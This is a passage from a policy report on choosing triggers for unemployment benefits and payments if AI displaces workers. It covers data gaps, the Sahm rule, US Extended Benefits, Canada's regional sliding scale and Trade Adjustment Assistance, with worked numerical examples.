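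Readings also need a baseline. Carbonaro reports 2027 unemployment forecasts of about 4.1 percent from J.P. Morgan, 4.3 percent from the Philadelphia Fed's survey of forecasters and 4.5 percent from the Congressional Budget Office. A rise to 4.5 percent next year would be within the range of ordinary forecasts, so it would be weak evidence of an AI shock.

### The data nobody has

No US source combines frequent updates, a very large sample, workers' ages and occupations, and their employers' use of AI. The monthly household survey is too small to follow young people in individual occupations, and it often records no occupation for people who have never worked. Census job records cover most workers but sort them by industry, which groups an insurer's programmers with its receptionists. ADP's records contain ages and occupations, but the firms are anonymous, so researchers cannot check which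 ones adopted AI.

Uncertainty about immigration affects the studies as well as the jobs report. The Census Bureau changed how it estimates migration for the 2024 American Community Survey, which altered each respondent's weight, the number of people that respondent represents. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues dropped the weights and counted each respondent equally, the gap for young workers in the most exposed occupations grew from 2 to 5 points.

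Several projects are trying to fill gaps in the data. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* uses ADP payroll records to show employment by age and AI exposure. The lab updates it monthly, which is much faster than most research, but it has the same limits as the study it extends. The payroll records are confidential, and the public can see only summaries.

The federal government's 2025 AI Action Plan directed the Labor Department to set up an AI Workforce Research Hub that would continually evaluate AI's effects on workers. GovAI's *Understanding AI’s Labor Market Impacts*, written while the Hub's launch was pending, proposes that it collect new data and publish frequent analyses. The Hub could combine confidential records from several agencies, which universities cannot easily do. It would be most useful if it linked employers' AI use to what later happened to their workers.

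Since March 2025, New York has asked employers filing advance notice of mass layoffs whether automation, including AI, contributed. The question costs almost nothing, but companies have reasons to answer misleadingly. Admitting that AI replaced staff may bring bad publicity, while blaming AI may please investors more than admitting to weak sales. The form also misses reduced hiring, where most of the evidence of an effect lies. Asking how many entry-level positions a firm filled in the past year would be more relevant and harder to answer misleadingly.

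### Who controls the numbers

Signposts are useful only if people trust whoever publishes them. In August 2025, President Trump fired the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after a weak jobs report with large downward revisions, and claimed without evidence that the figures were rigged. Revisions are normal because some employers report late, but officials who fear being fired for publishing them may be tempted to delay bad news.

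The November 2026 report is mildly reassuring on this point. The day before its release, according to Rainey, Trump told reporters that the chair of the Federal Reserve had praised the economy's job numbers as unprecedented. The bureau still reported a job loss the next day.

Neglect may damage the data more than political pressure does. A government shutdown kept the bureau from conducting its household survey in October 2025, so there is no official unemployment rate for that month. The share of sampled households that answered the survey fell from about 90 percent in 2013 to less than 70 percent in 2025. Lower response rates make the figures noisier and can bias them if the people who stop answering differ from those who continue. The problem is worst for small groups such as recent graduates, whom planners most need to watch.

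Tying benefits to a statistic would also give a government short of money an incentive to understate it. Using data from several producers reduces this risk. State records of unemployment claims, private payroll data and federal surveys each have flaws, but it would be difficult to distort them all in the same direction. Private data cannot replace the official figures, because researchers need national surveys to check whether a payroll company's customers resemble the rest of the economy.

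## Triggers: when a reading should start a program

A signpost affects policy only if somebody has decided which reading calls for action. A trigger is a reading chosen in advance, so that legislators do not have to agree on what counts as an emergency while one is under way.

### The parts of a trigger

A complete trigger has an indicator, a threshold, a rule for how long the reading must hold, an area it covers, a program it starts and a rule for ending that program. The best-known example comes from *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals*, in which the economist Claudia Sahm, then at the Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 sending money to every adult early in a recession.

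| Part | Sahm's proposal |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Rise in the unemployment rate from its low of the past 12 months |
| Threshold | 0.5 percentage points |
| How long it must hold | The rule uses three-month averages, so one odd month rarely sets it off |
| Area | The whole country |
| What it starts | Lump-sum payments worth 0.7 percent of GDP in total |
| What ends it | Payments stop after the first year unless unemployment rises by 2 points or more; they then continue yearly until it is within 2 points of its starting level |

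If *ū* is the three-month average of the unemployment rate, the Sahm rule fires in month *t* when

$$\bar{u}_t - \min(\bar{u}_{t-1}, \ldots, \bar{u}_{t-12}) \ge 0.5$$

Sahm uses the change in unemployment because the level that economists consider normal shifts over the decades. The right threshold also differs between countries. Econbrowser's *Sahm Rule* (2026) notes that Australia's central bank prefers a threshold of 0.75 points, and a surprise jump in unemployment there in November did not reach it.

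Some proposals for AI leave out most of these parts. OpenAI's *20 Ideas for AI-Era Industrial Policy* suggests cash, training and wage insurance that expand when disruption "exceeds defined thresholds", but its summary of the idea gives no indicator or level, so readers can't tell from it when the help would begin.

A trigger also needs rules for missing and revised data. There is no unemployment rate for October 2025, so any three-month average that includes that month is incomplete. The Bureau of Labor Statistics also revises the last five years of seasonally adjusted household figures each January, according to *The Employment Situation* (2026). The law should state how to fill a gap and whether a revision can cancel payments that have already begun.

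### Three triggers on the same path

Suppose unemployment has been steady at 4.0 percent and then rises by 0.2 points a month. A government could start a program based on a Sahm-type rule or when unemployment reaches a fixed level. That level could be 8.5 percent, at which a Senate bill would let benefits last 52 weeks (Blake, 2026, *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*), or the 10 percent in Anthropic's second tier.

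In month 3, the three-month average unemployment rate is 4.4 percent, 0.4 points above its low. In month 4 it reaches 4.6 percent, which triggers the Sahm-type rule. Unemployment passes 8.5 percent in month 23 and reaches 10 percent in month 30.

Subtracting a program's lead time from the month the trigger fires gives the latest month work can begin for the program to pay people as soon as the trigger fires. Month 0 is the last month before the rise.

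| Trigger | Fires in | Latest start with a 12-month lead time | Latest start with a 24-month lead time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sahm-type rule | Month 4 (4.8% unemployment) | Month −8 (4.0%) | Month −20 (4.0%) |
| Level of 8.5% | Month 23 (8.6%) | Month 11 (6.2%) | Month −1 (4.0%) |
| Level of 10% | Month 30 (10.0%) | Month 18 (7.6%) | Month 6 (5.2%) |

If the government starts building a program with a 12-month lead time only when the trigger fires, the program starts paying in month 16, 35 or 42. Unemployment is then 7.2, 11.0 or 12.4 percent, respectively.

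Preparation can matter more than a sensitive trigger. A program that can pay within two months helps people in month 25 even if it waits for a reading of 8.5 percent, which is sooner than a program that takes two years to build and helps them in month 28, even though building starts at the earlier Sahm-type signal. It is best to build the system beforehand and let the trigger control only the payments.

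The Sahm rule can miss a slow rise in unemployment. If unemployment rises steadily by *r* points a month, the three-month average ends up 12*r* above its low of the past year, so the rule fires only if *r* is at least 0.042. At 0.04 points a month, unemployment would climb from 4.0 to 8.8 percent in ten years without setting it off. A trigger fixed at 8.5 percent would catch that rise, but only after more than nine years.

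### When the help should stop

A program with a single threshold can switch on and off repeatedly. If unemployment alternated between 8.4 and 8.6 percent, a program with a threshold of 8.5 would start and stop every other month, and claimants could not plan around it. If the program started at 8.5 but stopped only below 7.5, it would keep running.

Recession indicators can also briefly recross their thresholds. In *Learning to Detect Recessions from Pseudo-out-of-sample Tests* (2025, revised October 2026), Michaillat notes that in the months after the 1990 and 2001 recessions, an indicator fell below its threshold and then briefly rose above it again. He counts a new recession only if the indicator has returned to zero since the last one.

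The gap between the two thresholds costs money. If unemployment falls by 0.1 points a month, stopping at 7.5 percent instead of 8.5 percent means ten more months of payments. The extra expense is often worthwhile because people who have been out of work longest tend to find jobs late in a recovery.

A trigger that measures a rise needs a different kind of stopping rule. Suppose unemployment climbs to 10 percent in month 30 of the example and stays there. By month 41, the three-month average is only 0.4 points above its low of the past year, so the Sahm reading is back below its threshold even though unemployment is still 10 percent. Sahm avoids this problem by ending payments based on how the level of unemployment compares with its starting level.

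AI could also cause job losses that ease and then grow again. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulates a labor market of about 250 jobs in which AI workers become available at 70 percent of the human wage. Unemployment peaks 9.1 points above its level in the same market without AI. The gap narrows to 2.9 points midway through the run, as dismissed workers find jobs and firms expand, then widens to 4.5 points by the end. A government that dismantled its program at the midpoint would soon need it again. It would do better to stop the payments but keep the staff and computer systems for a year or two.

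### Weighing false alarms against delay

A trigger gives a false alarm when it fires and there is no shock. A lower threshold gets help to people sooner but causes more false alarms, so a government has to compare the costs of the two mistakes. Suppose that over a decade a trigger gives *n* false alarms, each costing *F*, and that one real shock occurs. If the trigger takes *d* months to fire and each month of delay costs *H*, the total cost is

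$$nF + dH$$

The table applies this to the same rise of 0.2 points a month, using illustrative costs and numbers of false alarms. A false alarm costs $0.2 billion for job-search help, $2 billion for longer UI and $40 billion for a payment to every adult. A month of delay costs $1 billion, $2 billion and $10 billion respectively.

| Threshold (rise in points) | Months to fire | False alarms per decade | Job-search help | Longer UI | Payment to every adult |
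|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 3 | 3 | **3.6** | 12 | 150 |
| 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 4.2 | **10** | 80 |
| 1.0 | 6 | 0.2 | 6.0 | 12.4 | **68** |

All three measures use the same indicator, but each has a different best threshold, shown in bold. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.5 avoids two false alarms and adds a month of delay, so it is worthwhile if a false alarm is worse than half a month of delay. Raising it again to 1.0 is worthwhile only if a false alarm is worse than two and a half months of delay.

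Cheap and reversible measures should have sensitive triggers. An agency can cancel a contract for job-search advisers after a month, but it cannot easily recover money sent to every household. Longer unemployment insurance falls between the two, because few people draw the extra weeks if jobs are plentiful.

It is hard to estimate how often a trigger will be wrong. Michaillat had data on 15 US recessions since 1929, yet selecting indicators by how early they first warned of past recessions gave the worst results on later ones. Nobody has data on any past AI shock. A government should therefore distrust a threshold that works only if the estimated false-alarm rate is exactly right.

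### The Sahm rule's record and the 2024 signal

The Sahm rule had an excellent record when Sahm proposed it. With the figures available at the time, it would have fired early in each of the six recessions from 1973 to 2008, on average within three months of the start. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Direct Stimulus Payments to Individuals* (2019) added that the rule would have given no false signals in 50 years. It also fired correctly in March 2020.

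Waiting for an official declaration of a recession would be much slower. The National Bureau of Economic Research, whose committee dates US recessions, has announced them an average of 6.3 months after they began, and took 11 months in 2008.

The rule does worse over a longer period. *Recession Detection in Japan using Labor Market Data* (2026) lists false alarms in the United States in 1934, 1947 and 1959. Better tuning would not fix this, because Michaillat tried 4,356 indicators that use only the unemployment rate, with different averages, comparison periods and scales, and none detected all 15 recessions since 1929 without error.

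The rule fired in the summer of 2024, but no recession followed. It fired in July if unemployment rates are rounded to one decimal place, and in August if they are not. Michaillat and Saez (2024), in *Has the Recession Started?*, calculate a July reading of 0.53 from rounded rates and 0.49 from unrounded ones. The unrounded reading reached 0.54 in August.

Days before the July figures came out, Sahm herself told Fortune (2024) that the rule was probably exaggerating the weakness because the pandemic and immigration had changed the supply of workers in unusual ways. When many new people start looking for work, unemployment can rise without anyone losing a job. On the day the rule fired, she said she was not concerned that a recession had already begun (Daniel, 2024, *This recession indicator is flashing red*).

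Her own plan would have sent the checks anyway, as the magazine Reason pointed out. They would have totaled 0.7 percent of GDP, or $210 billion in a $30 trillion economy, while the Federal Reserve was still keeping interest rates high to bring down inflation. AEI, a conservative US think tank, made the same complaint about several bills in Congress that would have started recession benefits based on that summer's unemployment figures.

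Unemployment had risen, so some of the money would still have gone to people who needed help. But the episode weakens the case for tying a very large payment to this one indicator.

The Sahm rule could now miss a weak job market, because lower immigration and more retirements are holding unemployment down. The Sahm reading was zero in October 2026, according to EconoTimes' *US recession gauges show no alarms across four measures in October* (2026).

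### Job losses that no unemployment trigger detects

Suppose that 96 of the 100 people in a labor force have jobs and the other four are looking for work. Two workers then lose their jobs and give up looking. Employment falls by about 2 percent, but the unemployment rate rises only from 4.0 to about 4.1 percent, because the labor force has shrunk to 98 and still has four people looking for work. That increase is too small to trigger the Sahm-type rule, and the rate remains well below the 8.5 and 10 percent trigger levels.

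The losses could get much larger without changing this. If everyone who lost a job stopped looking for work, about 11 of the 96 workers would have to lose their jobs within a year before the Sahm-type rule fired. Unemployment would reach 10 percent only if 60 of them lost their jobs.

Sahm concluded that people leaving the labor force do not distort the signal, at least at the start of recessions. That is a fair reading of past recessions, when many laid-off workers kept looking for work. It is less reassuring if AI mainly stops young people from being hired, since many of them can stay in school instead of looking for work. In January 2026 she told Fortune (2026) that she worried about people who cannot find work when firms hire little but lay off few workers, because officials may conclude that there is no recession and nothing they need to do.

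A trigger that counts layoffs would also miss people who lose out on jobs because AI workers fill them as they open up. When *Displacement Is Endogenous* makes dismissals so expensive that firms stop making them, AI still reduces human employment by 5 workers, compared with 12.2 when firms can dismiss people.

The employment-to-population ratio, the share of adults who have a job, does fall with such losses. If another 60 adults in the example are outside the labor force from the start, the ratio falls from 96/160 (60.0 percent) to 94/160 (58.75 percent). A trigger that fired when the ratio fell by one percentage point in a year would catch this drop.

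Recent US figures show why this ratio also needs careful interpretation. In the year to November 2026, it slipped from 59.6 to 59.3 percent even though unemployment fell. But the ratio has barely changed since January's update of the population estimates, and the number of people outside the labor force who wanted a job fell by 547,000 in November. Retirement is a likelier explanation for the decline than hidden displacement.

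Aging would also eventually set off a trigger with a fixed threshold. If retirement lowered the ratio by 0.2 points a year, a trigger set two points below today's level would fire in ten years without any shock. Limiting the ratio to people aged 25 to 54 would help, but it would leave out the recent graduates who may be hit first.

### Joining indicators with "or" and "and"

A government can start a program when any one of several indicators passes its threshold, or only when all of them do. Suppose two independent indicators each detect 80 percent of shocks and give a false alarm in 10 percent of quiet years. If either indicator can start the program, the pair detects 96 percent of shocks and gives a false alarm in 19 percent of quiet years. If both are required, the pair detects 64 percent of shocks and gives a false alarm in 1 percent of quiet years. Real indicators tend to move together,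 so combining them changes these rates less in practice.

An "and" rule can also be faster. Michaillat and Saez take the rise in unemployment and the fall in job vacancies, each measured from its best level of the past year, and use whichever is smaller. The two series come from separate surveys and rarely give misleading readings in the same month, so the threshold can be 0.3 points instead of 0.5. From 1960 to 2022, this rule detected recessions an average of 0.8 months after they began, compared with 2.1 months for the Sahm rule. It was slower in 2008 because vacancies took time to fall.

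Combining indicators did not prevent the error of 2024. Michaillat and Saez's rule passed its threshold that spring, and in September they put the probability of a recession at 48 percent. The rule would also miss people who stop looking for work, because they are not counted as unemployed. Its reading can never be larger than the rise in unemployment, so it would stay near zero however far vacancies fell.

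For AI, it is probably better to start a program when either the unemployment rate or employment among people aged 25 to 54 crosses its threshold, rather than requiring both. Each threshold should be somewhat higher to limit false alarms. Unemployment reaching a fixed level could be a third trigger, to catch the slow rise that the Sahm rule misses.

Michaillat and Saez also use a second threshold of 0.8 points, above which they treat a recession as certain. A government could prepare at the lower threshold and pay at the higher one. Under that rule, agencies would have responded to their August 2024 reading of 0.54 by testing systems and training staff, at a small fraction of $210 billion.

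### Triggers for one occupation or region

A national average can hide heavy job losses in one occupation. If an occupation employs 1 percent of workers and half of them lose their jobs and look for new ones, national unemployment rises by only about half a percentage point. A trigger tied to that occupation alone would start a program much sooner.

Figures for small groups are noisy. Unemployment among Asian Americans rose from 2.8 to 3.5 percent between October and November 2026, which the Bureau of Labor Statistics classed as little or no change because the sample is small. Having more triggers also makes a false alarm more likely. If each of 50 states had a trigger with a 2 percent chance of a false alarm each year, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year would be 64 percent.

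Choosing which occupations a trigger should cover is also difficult. In a brief summarized in Digital Watch's *ILO warns against treating AI exposure indicators as job-loss forecasts*, the International Labour Organization warns that disruption is unlikely to stay within a few occupations, because shared skills and career moves link occupations. If displaced paralegals take office jobs that secretaries would have gotten, a trigger that covers only paralegals leaves out the secretaries.

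Even a real rise in one group's unemployment may have little to do with AI. Fairlie and Wu found some evidence that young graduates' unemployment in 2026 was related to whether an occupation's work can be done remotely. The trigger for a program that pays for AI displacement would therefore have to account for the cause of the rise, while a trigger based only on need would not.

Regional triggers are more practical, since people who lose work in the same town compete for the same vacancies. Extended Benefits already has state-level triggers. Narrow triggers suit help that is easy to withdraw, such as extra job-search staff or short courses. Income support should also have a national trigger, so that people do not go without it because no narrow trigger covers where they live or the work they do.

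### Starting a vote or a sliding payment

Sahm offered a version in which the trigger starts a vote in Congress instead of a payment. Before any recession, Congress would decide the size of the payments and who gets them, and agencies would prepare their systems. When the trigger fired, Congress would vote only on whether to make the payments. In 2024, legislators could have looked at the evidence on immigration and voted against them.

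Preparing in advance saves time even when a program needs a vote to start. In 2008 the Internal Revenue Service needed 60 days to program its systems after Congress had settled the details. Without advance preparation, it cannot send payments between late January and mid-May, when it is processing tax returns.

But a vote brings back the delay and bargaining that triggers are supposed to avoid. A payroll tax cut that began in 2011 took three laws, and it expired when unemployment was still 2.7 percentage points above its level before the recession. A government could reduce this risk by having payments begin after 30 days unless legislators vote to stop them.

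A legislative vote is most useful where a mistake would be expensive or the evidence is hard to reduce to a number. It makes less sense for extending unemployment insurance, where a false alarm costs little and people may run out of money while legislators debate.

Payments can also rise gradually with the indicator, like the digital dividend in *Resilient by Design*. Suppose Sahm's payments rose in a straight line from zero at a reading of 0.3 to the full $210 billion at 0.8. The two July 2024 readings, 0.49 and 0.53, would have led to payments of about $80 billion and $97 billion. With a single threshold of 0.5, the lower reading would have triggered no payments and the higher one the full $210 billion. The drawbacks are that a sliding scale pays something in many mild slowdowns and that people cannot easily predict how much they will get.

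### Who gains from moving the number

Once funding depends on an indicator, people have reasons to influence it, so it may track the job market less well than it did before. Economists call this general problem Goodhart's law, after Charles Goodhart.

A single firm has little influence over national figures. An employer that lays off 1,000 people raises the US unemployment rate by less than a thousandth of a percentage point. In an occupation of 20,000 people, the same layoffs would affect 5 percent of workers, and a few large employers could choose the quarter in which a trigger fired by timing their layoffs.

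Firms have much more control over the reasons they give for layoffs. Kaminska (2026) proposes that "AI-driven redundancies" automatically entitle the dismissed workers to shares in the company. If the shares were worth $50,000 per worker, a firm dismissing 100 people would save $5 million by calling the layoffs a reorganization. It could also avoid giving out shares by not replacing staff who leave. If the government paid for the workers' help instead, firms would have no reason to avoid the AI label, and might use it for cuts that had nothing to do with AI.

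States can affect any trigger that counts benefit claims. If 500,000 of a state's 10 million insured workers draw benefits, the rate is 5 percent. Stricter eligibility rules that removed a fifth of those claimants would lower it to 4 percent, and could end extra weeks of benefits for everyone else even though nobody had found a job. A state gains from a low reading if it shares the cost of those weeks, and from a high one if the federal government pays for them all. A trigger based on the household survey avoids most of this problem, because states do not decide who counts as unemployed in the survey.

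A national government can change the definitions or the threshold. It may want a low reading to save money, or a high one if checks would go out just before an election. The law can limit this by fixing the definitions, naming the date of the figures it uses, and having an independent body certify the result.

The way indicators combine also affects how easy a trigger is to manipulate. A government that wants to avoid paying can block an "and" trigger by suppressing one indicator, but it must suppress every indicator to block an "or" trigger. A sliding payment reduces the gain from manipulation. In the example above, moving the reading by 0.01 points changes the total by about $4 billion, but with a single threshold it could change the total by $210 billion.

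## What existing automatic programs have shown

Since 1970, Extended Benefits has let states with high unemployment pay unemployment insurance for longer without a new vote in Congress. The program switched on in every state except South Dakota in 2020, but often switched off while many people still needed it.

### How Extended Benefits switches on

EB uses two unemployment rates. The total rate is a three-month average of the state's ordinary survey-based rate. The insured rate is the number of people drawing regular UI divided by the number of workers in jobs that UI covers, averaged over 13 weeks. The insured rate leaves out graduates who never qualified, the self-employed, people who never applied and people who have used up their regular benefits.

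Congressional Research Service's *Unemployment Insurance* (2026) sets out the thresholds. The look-back is a second condition, which compares the current rate with earlier years.

| Rate | Threshold | Look-back | Extra weeks | Must states use it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insured | 5% | At least 120% of its average for the same weeks of the past two years | Up to 13 | Yes |
| Insured | 6% | None | Up to 13 | No |
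| Total | 6.5% | At least 110% of the rate in the same period of either of the past two years | Up to 13 | No |
| Total | 8% | Same as above | Up to 20 | No |

Once the Extended Benefits (EB) program turns on or off in a state, it stays that way for at least 13 weeks. When it turns off, payments stop immediately for everyone, including people who have just started receiving them.

The number of extra weeks also depends on how long regular benefits last. According to the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *How Many Weeks of Unemployment Compensation Are Available?*, 16 states now pay regular benefits for fewer than 26 weeks, and the basic extension is 13 weeks or half the regular maximum, whichever is smaller. In Arkansas, where regular benefits end after 12 weeks, Extended Benefits would add six, for a total of 18, compared with 39 in a state with 26 weeks of regular benefits.

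States pay half the cost. If 50,000 people drew all 13 weeks at the recent average benefit of $475, benefits would total about $309 million, of which the state would pay about $154 million. A state that declines the optional triggers avoids much of that expense. *Unemployment Insurance and Macroeconomic Stabilization* (Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese, 2019) found that no more than 11 states had ever adopted the total-rate trigger, except from 2009 to 2013, when the federal government paid the whole cost.

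*Extending Unemployment Insurance Benefits in Recessions* (Congdon and Vroman 2021) reports that 26 states and the District of Columbia adopted the total-rate trigger in response to the federal money in those years. Between 2008 and 2012, EB switched on in 42 of the 53 UI programs, and more than two-thirds of first payments came from states that had newly adopted the trigger. In the pandemic, 13 states adopted it again, but only for as long as the federal government paid.

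### How the look-back switches benefits off

If *u* is the total unemployment rate and *t* is the month, the look-back for that rate requires

$$u_t \ge 1.1 \times \min(u_{t-12},\, u_{t-24})$$

Suppose unemployment in a state jumps from 5 to 10 percent and stays there. A year later, the lower of the two earlier rates is still 5 percent, so the state needs a rate of 5.5 percent to keep EB. Once unemployment has been at 10 percent for two full years, both earlier rates are 10 percent and the state needs a rate of 11 percent. EB then ends, although jobs are as scarce as before and more people have been out of work for a long time.

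In 2010, Congress anticipated that Extended Benefits (EB) could end while unemployment was still high, so it let states compare their unemployment rate with the previous three years instead of two. The change only delayed the problem. EB started in California in March 2009, when the total unemployment rate was 9.7 percent. It ended in May 2012, with the rate at 10.9 percent, because none of the comparison years had a rate of 9.9 percent or lower. Nearly 100,000 Californians lost their benefits, according to *Why Extended UI Benefits were Turned Off Prematurely*, by Bell, Hedin and colleagues.

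The look-back is meant to keep a state whose unemployment is always high from drawing extended benefits permanently. But a lasting fall in demand for labor would also keep unemployment high, so the rule would end extended benefits in the scenario where people needed them longest.

### An insured rate that ignores the long-term unemployed

The insured rate has a different flaw. In 1980 and 1981 Congress removed people on extended benefits from the count, so the rate falls when claimants move from regular benefits to an extension, even if nobody finds a job. If 6 percent of covered workers are drawing regular benefits and half of them move to an extension, the insured rate drops to 3 percent.

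During the pandemic, Extended Benefits (EB) began in Minnesota in May 2020. Someone laid off there at the end of March could draw 26 weeks of regular benefits and then 13 weeks from a new federal emergency program. Those would have run out around Christmas, but EB ended in Minnesota on December 19. The official insured unemployment rate, which leaves out people on extensions, had fallen to 4.80 percent, just below the threshold. Bell and colleagues calculate that it would have been 7.41 percent with those people included. By April 2021, they found the same problem in 33 states and territories, where at least 300,000 people had been drawing EB.

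The insured rate also depends on what share of unemployed people get benefits. In 2018, among people who had been unemployed for a short enough time to be eligible, the share who drew regular UI ranged from 10.8 percent in North Carolina to 63.4 percent in New Jersey. If those shares held, the insured rate would reach 5 percent when total unemployment was roughly 8 percent in New Jersey and 46 percent in North Carolina. The real gap is smaller because more of the unemployed claim benefits in a recession.

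The two rates can even move in opposite directions. The National Employment Law Project found that unemployment in Florida rose from 3.4 to 4.3 percent during 2025 while the number of people who applied and qualified for UI fell by 12.8 percent. A trigger for AI should therefore not rely on benefit claims alone.

### Emergency laws on top of the rule

Because EB has reached so few people, Congress has usually passed a separate temporary program. The Congressional Research Service's *Extending Unemployment Compensation Benefits During Recessions* (2014) lists eight, created in 1958, 1961, 1971, 1974, 1982, 1991, 2002 and 2008. Congress added a ninth during the pandemic.

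Congress started most of these recession programs late. The 1991 program began eight months after the recession had ended. The 2008 program was unusually early, but it still began seven months after the recession did. The same history finds that a simple trigger that started help when the number of unemployed people had risen by one million over a year would have acted 8 to 12 months sooner than Congress did in the recessions it examined.

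The 2008 emergency program paid about $230 billion, almost eight times as much as Extended Benefits (EB) paid from 2008 to 2013. At their peak, the two programs and regular unemployment insurance together offered up to 99 weeks of benefits. But Congress had to pass 11 laws to keep the emergency program going, and it let the program lapse three times in 2010, once for seven weeks. Many claimants stopped filing during the gaps and had to apply again.

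The program ended permanently in December 2013. The Economic Policy Institute calculates that 27 states would have kept paying longer benefits in 2014 if the rule had been to continue them until unemployment fell to 6 percent. Congdon and Vroman cite research on the Great Recession in which the poverty rate of families rose by 13 percentage points when their benefits ran out.

Legislators can fit an emergency law to the crisis, which is an advantage over relying on an old rule. In 2020 Congress created a separate benefit that paid out $131.8 billion to the self-employed and others outside UI. EB could not have helped most of these people, since it requires at least 20 weeks of recent full-time work in a job that UI covers.

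### Repairing the trigger

Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese propose helping more unemployed people qualify for and claim regular unemployment insurance. They would have the federal government pay the full cost of Extended Benefits (EB) and remove the program's look-back requirement. They would also add weeks of benefits when unemployment passes 9 percent and again when it passes 10 percent, for a maximum of 73 weeks, and raise everyone's weekly benefit by $50 in states where EB is active.

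They simulated the cost of the last three in recessions of different severity, assuming that everyone eligible makes a claim. The figures are billions of dollars a year while unemployment is above 6.5 percent.

| Recession | EB under current law | Removing the look-back | Extra weeks at 9% and 10% | $50 more a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 13.0 | 0 | 0 | +13.3 |
| Severe, like 2008 | 15.7 | +7.7 | +3.1 | +17.6 |
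| Very severe | 20.6 | +10.9 | +18.2 | +23.7 |

Removing the look-back and adding the extra weeks are both good low-regret measures because they would cost nothing in a mild recession and pay out more when unemployment stays high. The $50 increase costs more, but it reaches people in the first months of a recession, when few have been out of work long enough to need an extension. Even one year into the severe recession, eligible people who had been unemployed for 27 to 46 weeks would make up only 0.8 percent of the labor force.

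These reforms suit recessions better than a slow decline in hiring. EB would stay off with or without them in the earlier example, where unemployment was only 4.8 percent but 53 percent of job searches outlasted six months of benefits. EB is off in every state today, even though an unusually large share of unemployed Americans have been out of work for more than six months. A trigger based on the share of claimants who use up their benefits would respond to such long spells of unemployment. That share tends to peak after a recession has ended, so it would work better as an additional trigger than as a replacement.

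### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's ordinary unemployment benefits become easier to get and last longer as a region's unemployment rate rises. Canada divides the country into 62 regions and updates each region's rate every month. People need 700 hours of insured work (20 weeks at 35 hours a week) to qualify where the rate is 6 percent or less, but only 420 hours (12 weeks) where it is above 13 percent.

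In Canada, the length of benefits also rises gradually with regional unemployment. Someone with 700 hours gets 14 weeks in a region with low unemployment, and each further percentage point of unemployment generally adds two weeks. The maximum is 45 weeks. The regional rate at the start of a claim sets its length, so a later fall in unemployment does not end anyone's benefits early. In a US state that uses the total-rate trigger, by contrast, a rise in unemployment from 6.4 to 6.5 percent can add 13 weeks at once.

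The lower entry requirement would help young workers with short job histories, whom EB leaves out, but it would not help graduates who have never worked. Oddly, two people laid off by the same employer can get different benefits if they live in different regions.

The Canadian government has twice overridden its unemployment benefit formula by changing the regional unemployment rates used in it. In 2020 it treated every region as if unemployment were at least 13.1 percent. In 2025, when US tariffs threatened jobs, it added one percentage point to regional rates and set a minimum of 7.1 percent. This was quicker than designing a new program, and the benefit offices already knew the rules.

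### Do longer benefits discourage work?

By most estimates, extending unemployment benefits prolongs unemployment only slightly. Studies that Chodorow-Reich and Coglianese review typically find that 13 more weeks of benefits lengthen unemployment by about one week. Raising the weekly amount has a larger effect. A 10 percent increase lengthens unemployment by about 5 percent.

It is hard to measure how longer unemployment benefits affect a state's unemployment rate, because high unemployment itself triggers longer benefits. Chodorow-Reich, Coglianese and Karabarbounis addressed this problem by using errors in the unemployment data. States received extra weeks of benefits based on early estimates of their unemployment rates, which statisticians later revised, so two states with the same true rate could have benefits of different lengths. Comparing such cases, they found almost no effect and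 could rule out a change in unemployment of more than 0.04 percentage points for each extra month of benefits. Over the 17 months that Congress added at the peak, that limit implies a total effect of at most about 0.7 points.

Another study, by Jesse Rothstein, estimated that the extensions raised unemployment in January 2011 by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points, when the rate was about 9 percent. Most of the increase came from people who kept looking for work when they would otherwise have given up. Since benefits require a job search, longer benefits can raise the unemployment rate without reducing the number of people with jobs.

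Studies disagree about how much extending unemployment benefits raises unemployment. Marcus Hagedorn and colleagues compared neighboring counties on opposite sides of state borders and found that extensions raised unemployment substantially, because workers held out for higher pay and firms created fewer jobs. Two other teams questioned that analysis and found much smaller effects, also using border counties. Ioana Marinescu's study of a large online job board found that people sent fewer applications when benefits lasted longer, but employers did not post fewer vacancies.

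The evidence supports longer benefits when jobs are scarce. It is less informative about benefits that last many years, because even the 99-week maximum was temporary and workers knew Congress might end it.

### Proving that trade took the job

Extended Benefits (EB) depends only on unemployment. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance (TAA), workers also had to show that they had lost their jobs because of trade. Three workers, a union, an employer or a state official could file a petition with the Labor Department. An investigator then checked whether competing imports had risen or the firm had moved production abroad, often by questioning the firm's customers. If the department approved the petition, workers in that group could apply to their state for training, longer benefits and other help.

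Eligibility depended heavily on the wording of the test. In 1981 Congress adopted a stricter test that required imports to be at least as important as any other cause of the layoffs. Suppose imports explain 40 percent of a firm's layoffs and weak demand explains 60 percent. The workers could qualify if imports only had to be an important cause, but not under the stricter test.

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, told the Labor Department that TAA had covered 2,619,136 workers since 2000. That is roughly 130,000 a year, while US employers lay off or dismiss around 20 million people in a typical year. Even fewer of them received help, because covered workers had to apply individually.

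Hyman (2018), in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*, estimated the program's effect on the workers it reached by comparing those whose petitions went to lenient investigators with those whose petitions went to strict ones. The department assigned cases almost at random, so the comparison is close to an experiment. Over ten years, approval raised a worker's total earnings by about $50,000, through higher pay and more time in work. The yearly gain had disappeared by the end of that period.

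This method measures the effect on borderline cases, where investigators might disagree. Workers who clearly lost their jobs to trade could have gained more or less. An earlier evaluation for the Labor Department compared participants with similar unemployed workers and found that participants earned less four years after losing their jobs. Hyman's design is stronger because it relies less on finding workers who are truly alike.

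The study also provides an argument against certification, because whether a group gets help can depend on which investigator handles its petition. If a lenient investigator approves 80 percent of petitions and a strict one approves 60 percent, the choice of investigator determines the outcome for a fifth of groups. TAA's authority to approve new groups lapsed in mid-2022, and since then only workers with earlier approvals have received benefits.

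### Should AI's victims have their own program?

TAA was cause-specific, while a cause-neutral program helps anyone who loses work. The Argument uses the example of radiologists to argue for cause-neutral help. About ten years ago, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton suggested that hospitals stop training radiologists because AI would take over their work. Radiologists are now in greater demand than ever, so a special subsidy for them would have gone to people who did not need it.

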